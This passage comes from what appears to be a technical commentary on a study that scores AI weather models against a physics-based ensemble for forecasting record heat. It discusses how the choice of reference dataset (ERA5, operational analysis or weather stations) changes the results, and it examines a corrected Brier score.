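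The main results use the Centre's operational analysis as the observation. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext2's Brier score was 24 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's, WeatherGen's was 21 per cent better and the corrected ensemble's was 14 per cent better. The choice between proper scores hardly mattered. For both the Brier score and the threshold-weighted CRPS, every competing forecast differed significantly from the raw physics-based ensemble at every threshold and lead time, across 420 combinations in total.

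The forecasts ranked differently on the share of records that exceeded every ensemble member, which is not a proper score. That share was 39 to 45 per cent for the physics-based ensemble, 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext2 and 9 to 16 per cent for the corrected ensemble. The corrected ensemble did about as well as WeatherNext2 on this measure partly because it forecast records too often, with about 72 occurring for every 100 it predicted three days ahead. Any forecaster can miss fewer records by widening the forecast, so the Brier score is a better guide.

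Changing the observations had a much larger effect. In 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 record cases and the operational analysis 795,818, where a case is one grid cell at one time. Only 317,268 cases are in both, or 29 per cent of those that are records in at least one dataset, although many of the others are on similar days in nearby cells. The datasets agree better on less extreme heat. At the 90th percentile, 65 per cent of the ERA5 cases are also in the operational analysis, compared with 51 per cent for records.

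Part of the disagreement comes from the grids. The operational analysis has a resolution of about 9 km and ERA5 about 31 km, so they represent mountains and coasts differently. They also differ in average temperature. Wessel and colleagues took the record thresholds from ERA5 for both datasets. If the operational analysis is always 1 °C warmer than ERA5 in some valley, a day there can count as a record in the operational analysis even though its ERA5 temperature is almost 1 °C below the record.

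Wessel and colleagues also checked the results against readings from 5,778 weather stations, using each station's own past values as thresholds. The table compares the AI models' Brier scores for record heat with those of the physics-based ensemble. The 72-hour forecasts are for midnight UTC, and the 84-hour forecasts are for noon UTC.

| Observations | WeatherNext2, 72 h | WeatherGen, 72 h | WeatherNext2, 84 h | WeatherGen, 84 h |
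|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational analysis | 24% better | 21% better | better | better |
| ERA5 | worse | worse | better | better |
| Weather stations | 10% better | 7% better | 19% better | 16% better |

Most of the AI models' deficit when scored against ERA5 came from records that exist only in the operational analysis. The AI models gave these events higher probabilities than the physics-based ensemble did, which raised their scores against the operational analysis but counted as false alarms against ERA5. The models had trained on the operational analysis and reproduced its detailed temperatures over mountains, where they lost most of their advantage when ERA5 was the reference.

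Two other comparisons support this explanation. An older AI model, trained only on ERA5 and tested on 2020, scored worst of all the models against the operational analysis but clearly beat the physics-based ensemble against ERA5. When scored against ERA5, the statistically corrected ensemble had a better overall CRPS than both 2022 AI models if the correction was fitted to ERA5, but only about matched the raw ensemble if the correction was fitted to the operational analysis.

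Wessel and colleagues consider the operational analysis more reliable because it uses a newer model, more observations and a finer grid. The station results support this view, since both AI models beat the physics-based ensemble at both lead times. Both analyses use data from these stations, but a forecast made three days earlier could not have used the reading it was scored against.

The AI models' advantage also appears smaller against the station observations than against the operational analysis. One likely reason is the mismatch between a station and a grid cell, since Wessel and colleagues compared each station with the nearest land cell. For all the models, far more records were above every ensemble member at the stations than in the operational analysis: 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based ensemble and 50 to 52 per cent for the AI models. Widening the forecasts, as Ben Bouallègue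 did, would make the comparison fairer.

### Correcting one dataset for its disagreement with the other

Wessel and colleagues also applied a corrected Brier score based on Ferro's method. They treated one dataset as the truth and the other as yes-or-no reports with errors, then swapped the roles.

Ferro's original version is doubtful here because the AI models learned from the operational analysis and may repeat its errors. Wessel and colleagues therefore used an extension by Ramon and colleagues, in which the probabilities of a missed record and of a false report depend on the forecast. They estimated these probabilities separately for each month and for ten ranges of forecast probability, combining all grid cells. On average, the extended score equals the score against the truth, but it is no longer proper. The calculation is unreliable where the two error probabilities add up to more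 than 0.95.

Without the correction, the physics-based ensemble scored better than the AI models against ERA5 at the highest thresholds for forecasts three days ahead. With the correction, the AI models scored better whichever dataset served as the truth. Wessel and colleagues see this as strong support for the AI models, even if it is unclear which dataset is better.

The support is weaker than it seems, because both datasets cover every case. Suppose a model gives a 20 per cent chance of a record in each of 100 cases. ERA5 has 10 records, the operational analysis has 20, and 5 are in both. The ordinary Brier score is 0.10 against ERA5 and 0.16 against the operational analysis.

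If ERA5 is the truth, the operational analysis reports 5 of the 10 real records, and wrongly reports 15 of the other 90 cases. The corrected score is then 1.54 for each reported record and −0.26 for each other case, which averages

(20 × 1.54 − 80 × 0.26)/100 = 0.10.

When the error probabilities come from the same cases with the same forecast, the corrected score always equals the ordinary score against the dataset chosen as the truth, here ERA5. Correcting the operational analysis towards ERA5 should therefore have put the physics-based ensemble ahead at the highest thresholds, as scoring directly against ERA5 did.

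The different result probably comes from how Wessel and colleagues estimated the error probabilities. They combined lead times, although the AI models did better against ERA5 at noon than at midnight. They also combined all forecast probabilities below 10 per cent, which must include most forecasts of record heat. Within that range, a model trained on the operational analysis may give higher probabilities where that analysis has a record and ERA5 does not. The correction cannot remove this advantage if it uses the same error probabilities for the whole range.

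The opposite correction, from ERA5 towards the operational analysis, also put the AI models ahead, but this adds little evidence because they were already ahead when scored directly against the operational analysis. The correction is more useful when the error probabilities come from a limited comparison, such as the one between pilots' icing reports and research aircraft, and no better observations exist for the remaining cases. When two complete datasets are available, the ordinary scores against each are easier to interpret, and independent station readings can help decide between the datasets.
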